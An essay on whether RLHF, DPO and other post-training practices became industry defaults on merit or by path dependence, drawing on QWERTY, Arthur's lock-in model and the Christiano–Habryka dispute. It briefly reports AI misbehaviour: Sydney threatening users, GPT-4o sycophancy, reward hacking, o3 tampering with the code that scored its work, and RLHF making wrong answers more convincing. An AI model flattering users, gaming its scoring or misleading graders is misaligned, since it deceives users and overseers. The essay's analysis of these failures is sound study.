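# Whether early alignment techniques and safety practices harden into industry defaults

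## How an early choice can become a lasting default

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, share many practices. They train their models on judgments of which of two answers is better, and they teach them to refuse some requests and to act as a helpful assistant. Many publish a document describing each major model, and several have a written policy on severe risks. A few laboratories settled on these practices between 2017 and 2023, and most of the industry now uses some version of them. The practices may have become standard because they worked better than the alternatives or because they came first and were easy to copy, and the reason may differ from one practice to another.

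A default is a practice that developers follow unless they have a special reason not to. It hardens when it becomes difficult to abandon, so it can outlast the original reasons for adopting it.

Railway gauge is a simple example from outside AI. The rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart on more than half of the world's routes. As Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence*, an overview of the economic literature, the engineer George Stephenson knew this gauge from the coal tramways near Newcastle and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and engineers have usually favored a broader gauge than his. But later companies adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to so that trains could run straight through. Many engineers today would pick a broader gauge if they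 could choose afresh, but they do not think the gain would justify the cost of conversion.

The popularity of a safety practice is some evidence that it is good if developers chose it on its merits, but poor evidence if they inherited it, as the railways inherited Stephenson's gauge. In that case, a better method may be going unused.

### Making a language model

Developers train a language model in two stages, starting with pretraining, which is the larger. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, a computer runs through huge quantities of text, has the model predict each next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the numbers after every error. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training is all the later training that turns this text predictor into a usable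 product. Developers have the model imitate well-written answers, train it on preferences between answers, and reward it for solving problems whose solutions a program can check. Much of a chat assistant's familiar behavior, including its refusals, comes from post-training. Developers can redo post-training on an existing model, but changing pretraining means repeating the larger stage, so a default set in pretraining is likely to be more expensive to revisit.

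### Path dependence and the typewriter

Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the order of early events and not only on the merits of the options. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economist Paul David asked why computer keyboards still use that layout.

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout by trial and error while trying to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the design. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 such machines. Competitors soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, some with a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. QWERTY was not yet in a strong position. Touch typing arrived late in the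 decade, and its inventors had designed it for Remington's keyboard from the start. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as well.

David attributed this to three conditions. The first was technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of the system depended on each other. A keyboard, for example, was worth more to an office if typists already knew it. The second was economies of scale, since each new user made the layout cheaper for later users. The third was quasi-irreversibility, meaning that the investment in skill was hard to undo. Because retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's keyboard was cheap, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

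### The adoption model, worked with numbers

A practice has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive to the next adopter as more people use it. Users may learn from experience and improve it, or they may gain from doing what others do, as drivers gain from keeping to the same side of the road. The economist Brian Arthur built a small model of the consequences in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), later published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

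Two options, A and B, compete. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose whichever option is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8. The other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value for everybody who comes later. Write *a* and *b* for the numbers who have already chosen A and B. Someone who by nature prefers B will choose A when

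8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, that is, when *a* − *b* > 20.

Suppose 80 people have chosen A and 59 have chosen B. A is now worth 16 to a natural B-lover and B is worth 15.9, so the B-lover takes A. This widens A's lead and gives the next B-lover even more reason to take A, so everyone chooses A from then on. By symmetry, B wins for good once it leads by more than 20. The threshold is the initial difference in taste divided by the value each earlier adopter adds (2 ÷ 0.1). If each adopter added 0.2, a lead of more than 10 would be enough.

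Until the lead reaches the threshold, chance determines which option gets ahead. Each person follows their own taste, so the lead rises or falls by one depending on who arrives next. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical restatement, treats this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, here at +21 and −21. The walk eventually reaches one of them. If neither option starts ahead, each wins half the time, and the standard formula gives an average of 21 × 21 = 441 adopters before the walk ends (assuming that a person who is exactly indifferent keeps to their first preference). A head start of ten adopters raises A's chance of winning to 31 in 42, or about 74 percent.

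Once one side has won, small inducements don't change anyone's choice. When A leads by 120, someone who naturally prefers B would need a bonus of more than 10 to choose B, which is more than B was worth to them at the start.

Adopters following this rule don't consider which option would be better in the long run. That hardly matters in the version above, since each option suits half the population. But Arthur also considered a case where everyone has the same tastes and one option has more room to improve. Option A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. They would be equally valuable with 30 adopters each, and with 90 each, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. Yet no one adopts B, because the first adopter chooses A for its higher starting value, and each later adopter has a stronger reason to do the same. A wins in whatever order people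 arrive, so the loss comes entirely from choosing by present value, not from chance.

Arthur concluded from this that when returns increase, an option's dominance does not show that it was superior. A winner's merits can reasonably explain its success when returns diminish, as when a popular resource grows scarce and expensive, because accidents of timing then average out. Arthur also acknowledged that if the benefits of popularity level off, so that having a hundred users is no better than having fifty, two options can share a market indefinitely.

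### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the keyboard example first. David had relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. The design researcher Donald Norman estimates about 10 percent. Both figures are far below the dramatic loss in the popular story, and the claim that retraining would not pay for itself appears to hold. Liebowitz and Margolis did not answer David's account of how QWERTY won through the typing schools. So the most famous case of lock-in may well be path dependent,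 but the harm is modest.

Their general argument came five years later. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- First degree: the starting point has lasting effects, but the path is as good as any other. Two video formats are equally good and one of them happens to win.
- Second degree: the path turns out worse than another would have been, but nobody could have known this when choosing, and changing now would cost more than it is worth.
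- Third degree: the path is worse, and a feasible way of getting onto the better one exists, or existed at the time, yet people did not take it. The error is, in their word, remediable.

They accept that the two weaker degrees are everywhere but deny that these are a problem for ordinary economics. Remediable error would be, but they think it is rare because anyone who knows of a better option can usually make money by moving people to it. In Arthur's second example, an owner of B could pay early adopters to accept the low initial value and recover the money later. Across 100 adopters, B creates value of 1,750 and A only 1,450, so B's owner can outbid A's. (Their figure for B, 2,090, counts ten adopters too many, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion.) Lock-in to a remediable error therefore requires somebody who knows enough to see the better path but fails to profit from it, and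 adopters who look no further than their next payoff.

Their main historical example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American home market for two years. VHS machines went on sale there in the summer of 1977 with a longer recording time, outsold Betamax within months, and led by more than two to one by mid-1979. Consumers preferred VHS, and Betamax's early lead did not save it. Laboratory evidence also supports their view. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran market experiments in 2009 and found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product.

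Puffert counters this with the example of British railways' small, badly braked coal wagons, which survived until the government nationalized the railways and mines after the Second World War. One historian estimates that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But the mines owned many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay compensation. The savings would also have been small until a large share of the fleet had changed, so no single company could profit by going first. Whether this counts as remediable depends on what it would have cost to change the rules, which nobody has worked out. Puffert's broader reply seems right: people usually choose early, before anyone knows the payoffs, and one outcome can be substantially worse than another without anyone having been foolish.

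Liebowitz and Margolis wanted to know whether markets fail, but someone asking whether an AI safety practice is standard on its merits has as much reason to care about second-degree path dependence as third-degree, since in both cases the practice is common and something else would have been better. Their remedy also depends on someone being able to collect the gain. Sony and its rival JVC owned their formats, but nobody owns the idea of refusing a dangerous request or publishing a description of a model, so nobody can subsidize a better version and bill later users for it. A developer with a better training method can still use it to sell a better product. That should work well where customers notice the improvement, and less well where the benefit is a reduced risk that they never see.

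People can always claim that a neglected option would have been superior if it had received the same years of development, as some say of electric cars and alternative nuclear reactor designs. Liebowitz and Margolis call such claims hypothetical path dependence and warn that no evidence could refute them. No evidence could establish them either. Claims for a rival AI method that no large developer has tried at full scale have the same problem.

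### Why organizations grow alike

Arthur's adopters copy each other only because an option becomes more valuable as more of them choose it. Sociologists have described pressures to conform that operate even when wider adoption adds no value. *The iron cage revisited*, a 1983 article by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), introduced institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organizations in one field to grow alike through rules, imitation and shared professional training.

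Coercive isomorphism is conformity under pressure from those an organization depends on, such as governments, funders or large customers. The pressure may be a law, or only the knowledge that a funder expects the organization to take a certain form. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recalls an example the two sociologists studied, the New York public television station WNET. The station relied partly on government money, and after the Reagan administration cut its funds, it took care not to upset its critics in Washington.

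Mimetic isomorphism occurs when managers cannot tell which way of working is best, so they copy the methods of an organization that looks successful. Copying may be sensible, since it saves them the work of finding out for themselves, but they have not tested the methods they adopt.

In normative isomorphism, staff who trained in the same programs, read the same papers and move between the same employers bring a shared sense of how a competent organization does things. Consultants can have a similar effect. WNET's consultants proposed a more top-down structure, and the station came to resemble other broadcasters.

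These pressures can outweigh merit, at least in a survey. Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues asked public employees to choose between two systems, one of which was backed by coercive, mimetic or normative pressure. The employees leaned toward that system when the two performed equally well, and tended to do so even when the researchers had told them it was the worse one. AI developers may not behave this way, and a survey choice has no consequences for the person making it.

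### Four questions to put to each practice

It would be easy, with these theories in hand, to look at an industry in which everyone does the same thing and conclude that lock-in or imitation must be at work. That does not follow. As *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* recounts, early organization theorists expected organizations in one environment to take similar forms simply because each was looking for the most efficient fit. A good method spreads too. Ten companies may use the same technique because it is the best, because the first company's tools were free, because a regulator asked for it, or because their engineers all learned it at the same place, and a survey of the ten would look the same in every case. The history of the practice is what separates these explanations, and four questions bring out the relevant parts of it:

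1. Was a workable rival available when developers adopted the practice?
2. By what route did the practice spread?
3. Did it persist after evidence of something better?
4. What does switching cost?

If a practice had no workable rival, it was adopted because nothing else did the job, not because of an accident of timing. A rival was workable only if a developer could have used it then, with the knowledge and equipment of the time. A proposal that became practical five years later does not qualify, although its late arrival may matter for whether the default persisted.

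Public records partly show how a practice spread. If a developer compared two methods and published the results, that is evidence that it chose on merit. Identical wording in two companies' policies suggests copying, and a burst of adoptions just after a new law suggests that the law forced the change. How a practice spread doesn't settle whether it is good, since a company may copy a method that someone else tested carefully.

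Persistence is the most telling of the four where evidence exists. If a practice survives after a better alternative has been demonstrated, something other than merit may be keeping it in use. Betamax, by contrast, lost its lead within a few years of a better product appearing, as we would expect in a market that rewards merit. The evidence that the alternative is better needs checking, though. The claim that the Dvorak keyboard is better than QWERTY was repeated for years on the basis of a weak experiment.

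The cost of switching helps explain why a technology persists. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of notes on the literature, states that staying with the old technology is a Nash equilibrium unless the present value of the gain exceeds the cost of switching. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody does better by changing alone, even though everyone might be better off if they all changed. Some of the cost falls on the company itself, which has to retrain staff, rewrite software and repeat tests. Some depends on others, as it did for railways, which could not usefully change gauge while their neighbors kept the old one. A developer that can change a training method internally faces only the first kind. If it knows of a better method and could switch at little cost, but keeps the inferior one, Arthur's model cannot explain why, and one has to look to law, imitation or professional habit.

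## Preference training and whether it won on merit

Of these practices, preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers, is the easiest to apply the four questions to. OpenAI, which did the most to establish it, was using a simpler method at the same time and published some comparisons of the two.

The original form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is attractive because people can often recognize a good answer that they would struggle to write, let alone define in code.

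### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of preference training that became the usual reference. The researchers started with GPT-3, a pretrained OpenAI model that often ignored instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

1. Demonstrations: contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
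2. Comparisons: for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. From the pairs the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
3. Reinforcement learning: the model from step 1 answered about 31,000 prompts with no person involved. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

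The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to human choices. If *d* is A's score minus B's score, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 percent. The reward model is trained to assign a high probability to the choices the contractors made. Its penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability: 0.31 if it scored the preferred answer 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower. Only the gap between scores affects the probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

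In step 3 the model does not simply chase the highest score. For each answer, it maximizes

score − β × ln(probability of the answer now ÷ probability under the step 1 model).

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its strength. With β at 0.5, an answer that the model has become ten times more likely to give loses about 1.15 points. The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates human judgment and is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes an early OpenAI case in which researchers trained a model too heavily on a reward for positive sentiment, and it ended up steering every prompt toward a wedding party.

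Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tests, an effect they called an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed some ordinary pretraining text into step 3, which recovered most of the lost performance. They had adoption in mind, writing that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It gets a similar result without steps 2 and 3 as separate stages. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes DPO as adjusting the language model through a loss function built on the Bradley-Terry reward model.

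The trick uses a known solution to the objective above. The best possible model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 1, and β is 0.5, the best model gives the higher-scoring answer e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other.

DPO reads this relation backwards. If a model has come to favor A over B by a factor of 7.4 more than the starting model did, its implied score gap is 0.5 × ln 7.4 = 1, and Bradley-Terry turns that into a 73 percent preference for A. The language model's own probabilities therefore do the job of the reward model. The rescaling factor is the same for both answers, so it drops out of the gap. Training minimizes

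−ln [1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)], where *g* = β × (ln of A's probability ratio − ln of B's probability ratio),

A is the answer people preferred, and each ratio compares the current model with the starting one. A developer can run this on a fixed set of comparisons with the same software it uses for supervised fine-tuning.

DPO arrived too late to be a workable rival when OpenAI adopted RLHF, and it still needs human comparisons. But developers who took it up dropped the most awkward parts of RLHF soon after this simpler option appeared. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists DPO as a standard stage in open recipes by 2024. This quick change suggests that RLHF was much less locked in than the QWERTY keyboard layout.

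### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Modern preference training began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of an AI system's behavior, then trained the system on a reward learned from those choices. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviors.

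The project had a safety motive. Its first author, Paul Christiano, saw it as groundwork for harder methods in which AI systems would help people judge work they could not judge alone. By his account, most machine learning researchers then thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. A first attempt with language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2019 OpenAI published work applying the method to the style of text continuations, and in 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons to train models that summarize text. Ouyang and colleagues then built InstructGPT, a model family that extended the method from summaries to the range of tasks OpenAI's customers requested. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained with RLHF and offered free through a chat window. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users two months later.

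### What InstructGPT's results measured

The best-known result is that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model.) Because GPT-3 had no post-training, this comparison measures the combined effect of training on demonstrations and RLHF, and the two can't be separated. The result held when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, but that isn't training. The win rates at equal size also combine the two effects. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in about 85 percent of comparisons, and in about 71 percent when GPT-3 had the examples.

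A less famous comparison in the paper comes much closer to isolating the effect of RLHF. InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised baseline, the product of step 1 alone, 73.4 percent of the time, give or take 2 points. That is a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 1. OpenAI also reported that its contractors rated InstructGPT's quality much higher than that of supervised models. So whatever one thinks of the 1.3-billion-parameter headline, RLHF improved substantially on demonstrations alone, at least in the graders' judgment.

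Still, the comparison was unequal, because InstructGPT had both the demonstrations and the rankings, and its reinforcement learning run used about twelve times as much computing as the supervised run. The comparison doesn't show how well the supervised model would have done if OpenAI had spent the ranking money on more demonstrations. The graders came from the same pool of contractors whose rankings had trained the reward model, though a separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

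Other training methods of the time did worse. Researchers elsewhere were teaching models to follow instructions using FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. InstructGPT beat versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0 in 78 and 79 percent of comparisons, respectively, and both versions did slightly worse than OpenAI's supervised baseline.

The safety results were more mixed. InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers to tasks such as summarizing a given text, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced toxic text about 25 percent less often than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but not without that request, and it was no less biased. In the human evaluation, the supervised model was the least toxic but also the least preferred, perhaps because its answers were very short or broken. These results gave a developer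 in 2022 a reason to use RLHF if it wanted answers that people liked, but not if it cared about toxicity alone.

The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Since the run took so little computing, a 73 percent win rate would have been a good reason for any company selling a language model to try the method.

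### The supervised models that OpenAI sold

For most of 2022, though, OpenAI's customers were not using RLHF models. In January, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default in the company's API, which developers pay to use. A footnote added that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different" training method. OpenAI later described that method, which it called FeedME, as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that contractors had rated 7 out of 7.

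Many informed people missed this. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* is a correction by a researcher who had spent months attributing the odd habits of text-davinci-002, then a leading OpenAI model, to RLHF. The model had not been trained with RLHF. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of deceiving readers for ten months, while one reply blames documentation that was easy to misread. The footnote gives some support to the second, more charitable reading.

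The episode also answers the first of the four questions: a workable rival existed, since OpenAI was selling it. In November 2022 the company released text-davinci-003, which, unlike the rival, used PPO and a reward model, so outsiders could compare the two products.

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* has the most useful numbers. Scale had supplied the human feedback for the new model, so it had an interest in a good result, but its results were mixed. With four examples in the prompt, the RLHF model was 87.2 percent accurate at separating positive from negative and neutral reviews in a set of 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, while the supervised model was 91.6 percent accurate. Without examples, the RLHF model was more than 30 percent more accurate. Graders preferred its explanations about three times in four when it was given no examples and the supervised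 model was given one. It could write rhyming verse, which its predecessor mostly could not. It was also wordier, averaging 42 words to its predecessor's 23 when asked for a one-sentence summary.

So RLHF helped most when the user asked for something without giving examples. That matters a great deal to a member of the public typing into a chat window, but little to a programmer who can add four examples to a prompt. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* that human raters scored text-davinci-003 higher, though it was not fundamentally more capable than its base model. A blog's copy of OpenAI's documentation, *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), describes the supervised model as having "similar capabilities" to the RLHF one.

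The comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI cautioned that its models could differ in training data as well as method. And according to Leike, the top-rated answers used in FeedME came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those were RLHF models, FeedME was partly trained to imitate RLHF's output, and its good performance is weaker evidence of what a company could have done without RLHF. The two methods are similar in any case. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents a technique like FeedME, rejection sampling, as a natural step before full RLHF. A reward model picks the best of several answers, and the developer trains the language model on those. OpenAI had both a milder and a stronger way of using human ratings, and it moved to the stronger one even though it took more work, which suggests it thought that method was better.

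### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

Christiano, who had led the early work on RLHF and left OpenAI in 2021, defended it in 2023 against critics who thought it had hastened dangerous AI by making models more useful. He argued that RLHF was not that important commercially because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with the end user, made it easy to try, and released it when the public had no idea how good language models had become. In his view, supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

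Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed a bottleneck that kept chatbots from becoming products. He argued that writing enough good dialogues for supervised training would have been far more painful and would have given a company much less control over what the model said, when embarrassing remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He guessed that ChatGPT had drawn something like $10 billion of extra investment into AI, which he considered harmful.

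Habryka was wrong that preference training was the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. As Christiano pointed out, the models behind ChatGPT had a stronger base than GPT-3, which dates from 2020. The fair comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, where Christiano saw a real but modest gain. But he conceded that OpenAI could and did collect supervised data, and that supervised fine-tuning was just worse.

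They also disagreed about what would have happened without the early safety researchers. Christiano thought somebody would certainly have done RLHF. He believed John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and said the team specialized in reinforcement learning and would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He had a good point about timing, because a method that only one circle of researchers was pursuing in 2022 might have arrived a few years later without them. But it probably would not have stayed unused for long, given its low cost and the measured gain.

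The two accounts have much in common on the question of merit. If RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck, companies adopted it because it worked. If it was only somewhat better than imitation learning, they still had a reason to prefer it, and Christiano expected them to find it. Neither account depends on an early accident that later developers could not undo. But the smaller RLHF's advantage was, the more habit and copying among developers could explain why nearly everyone settled on the same method so quickly.

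One reader of the exchange suggested that both sides could be right. Supervised training and RLHF might usually produce similar answers but differ much more in how often they produce a terrible one. Demonstrations show a model what to do, but rankings can also push it away from answers that people dislike. Benchmarks and average ratings would miss most of the difference in terrible answers, but a company worried about bad publicity would notice it.

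### Sydney as a natural experiment

Microsoft launched a chatbot, internally named Sydney, in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and early users found that it argued, threatened and declared love. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, it tried to persuade a *New York Times* columnist to leave his marriage. Habryka believed Sydney was trained with the next best technology after RLHF, and he called the result economically unviable.

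If that were right, Sydney would be close to the experiment one wants, in which a rich company releases a strong model without RLHF. But Microsoft never published how it trained Sydney. The claim that it skipped RLHF goes back to the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who inferred it from outside the company. Microsoft had only a few months after ChatGPT appeared, which was not enough time to build an RLHF system from scratch. Its public description of the safety work covered fine-tuning, simulated conversations and classifiers, but did not mention reinforcement learning. Sydney also fell into repetition, as models without RLHF tend to. Microsoft later confirmed a separate part of Gwern's guess, that the underlying model was an early GPT-4. According to Engadget's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI had warned Microsoft about launching without further training.

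These clues make it likely, but not certain, that Sydney had little or no RLHF. "Further training" could mean several things, and a Microsoft manager who mentioned "RLHFed models" in March 2023 was describing an update, so the remark doesn't settle whether Sydney had RLHF in February.

Even if Gwern was right, too much else was different. Sydney could search the web, so it could read news stories about its own bad behavior and bring them into the conversation, and users planted text online for it to find. The same manager explained that in long conversations the system lost track of who had said what and began to continue the user's side of a quarrel. Microsoft's first remedy was to cap the length of conversations. Haste also played a part. Fortune (2023) found a November 2022 complaint on Microsoft's support forum from a user in India who reported that Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant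 and doomed", so the company had some warning before the launch. But HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready* quotes an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had first done a lot of work on a "safety harness".

One participant in the debate noted that neither text-davinci-002 nor an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA showed Sydney's repetition, though both were trained without RLHF. He concluded that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. If so, Sydney is poor evidence of what a careful company could have achieved without RLHF, which weakens Habryka's reading. But the earlier models did not have long conversations with millions of curious members of the public, so they don't show that Christiano was right either. Sydney is therefore only weak evidence for Habryka's reading. The 73 percent win rate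 over the supervised baseline is much better evidence that RLHF had merit, because the same researchers trained both models and the same people judged them.

### Weaknesses, and whether a rival would have avoided them

A method can beat its rivals and still have serious faults. Whether preference training is a case of lock-in depends on whether developers in 2022 passed over an alternative without its faults.

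Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of release because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. The company later pointed in part to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People like agreement, so training on their ratings teaches a model to agree. Imitating demonstrations might have avoided some of this, since a contractor writing a sample answer has no user to please, but FeedME probably would not have. An outside researcher tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy and found it in none of the base models but in some of those trained with RLHF or FeedME. Selecting answers by human rating therefore seems to be enough to cause sycophancy.

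Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, as the wedding-party model did. Milder forms are easy to overlook. InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was because they had told contractors to reward modesty about uncertain claims. The long-windedness that Scale measured may have a similar origin. Pure imitation has an advantage here because the model has no score to exploit. FeedME is an intermediate case because it favors high-rated answers but only uses ones that an existing model has already written, which leaves less room for extreme behavior. Reward hacking can still occur when a program replaces the human raters. In 2025 the testing organization METR caught OpenAI's o3, a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, tampering with the code that scored its work.

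Preference training also has trouble with answers that evaluators cannot judge. In work presented in 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to hard reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the model more convincing without making it better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted incorrect answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. This weakness worries safety researchers most, since it should get worse as models surpass the people who grade them. Christiano had expected it from the start and wanted RLHF as a first step toward something better.

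None of preference training's rivals in 2022 solved the problem of graders who cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Demonstrations require someone who can produce the right answer, which is usually harder than checking one, and FeedME relied on the same kind of human rating. Filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data, which a few researchers had tried, does not help a grader judge a proof. The public task collections came closest, since a computer could check the answers to many of their tasks. But classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers wanted, and most of the rest was open-ended writing.

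## How open recipes, shared tools and copied outputs spread a method

OpenAI compared RLHF with a simpler method before choosing RLHF. Later developers could adopt it without repeating the comparison, because by the end of 2023 they could download preference data, training code and evaluation tools, each of which incorporated decisions other people had made.

### What Meta borrowed for Llama 2

Llama 2, a family of Meta models with downloadable weights, is a well-documented early case. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes reward models trained on 2.9 million comparisons, 1.4 million from Meta's own annotators and the rest from public datasets. About 166,000 of the public comparisons came from HH-RLHF, which Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants and then released. Meta started with the public sets while its annotators were still working, and kept them because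 its experiments showed no harm from doing so.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers had found that the two sometimes conflict, and Meta cited that finding when it built a separate reward model for each. Meta included all 44,000 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons in the safety model's training data. The resulting model matched Anthropic's harmlessness labels 74.7 percent of the time and Meta's own safety labels 64.5 percent, though Anthropic's pairs may have been easier to judge. Some of Llama 2's safety training therefore relied on judgments by people working for a competitor. It is unclear whether later Llama models used the same data, since *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found nothing about it in Meta's follow-up work. Academic researchers also used HH-RLHF. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language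 Models Part II* (2024), for example, applied it to the smallest Llama 2 model.

Meta also kept the two-answer comparison. It wrote that other ways of collecting preferences were worth considering but left them for future work. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert calls the pairwise format "a convention, not a law". Annotators could instead give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, mark its good and bad words, or write a critique. Developers have tried all of these but seldom use the richer ones because they are harder to collect.

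Meta did not copy everything. For the supervised step, it set aside millions of public examples because its tests showed that 27,540 of its own, written to a higher standard, gave better results.

### A chat model in a few hours

Few newcomers could pay for a million human comparisons. In March 2023 a Stanford group showed a cheaper way to do the supervised step by training a model, Alpaca, on instructions and answers that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had written. Developers could thus train a model to imitate an RLHF model's answers without running RLHF themselves.

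Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, did the same for the rest of the pipeline. They worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and rebuilt InstructGPT's stages with AI models in place of the contractors:

1. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5.
2. They took preferences from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. The top-rated answer became the preferred one, and they picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one.
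3. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 chips. The team left safety out, partly because suitable synthetic data was harder to put together. As a result, anyone who followed the recipe as written got a helpful model with no safety training of its own.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, while the largest Llama 2 chat model, ten times its size, scored 6.86. GPT-4 grades the answers on MT-Bench, and it had also supplied the preferences Zephyr learned from. It gave its own answers 8.99, the highest score in the comparison. In a second test, AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003. Tunstall and colleagues noted that scores on such tests track human ratings closely, but that AlpacaEval's questions may not resemble real use. Zephyr was also much weaker than the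 commercial models at mathematics and code.

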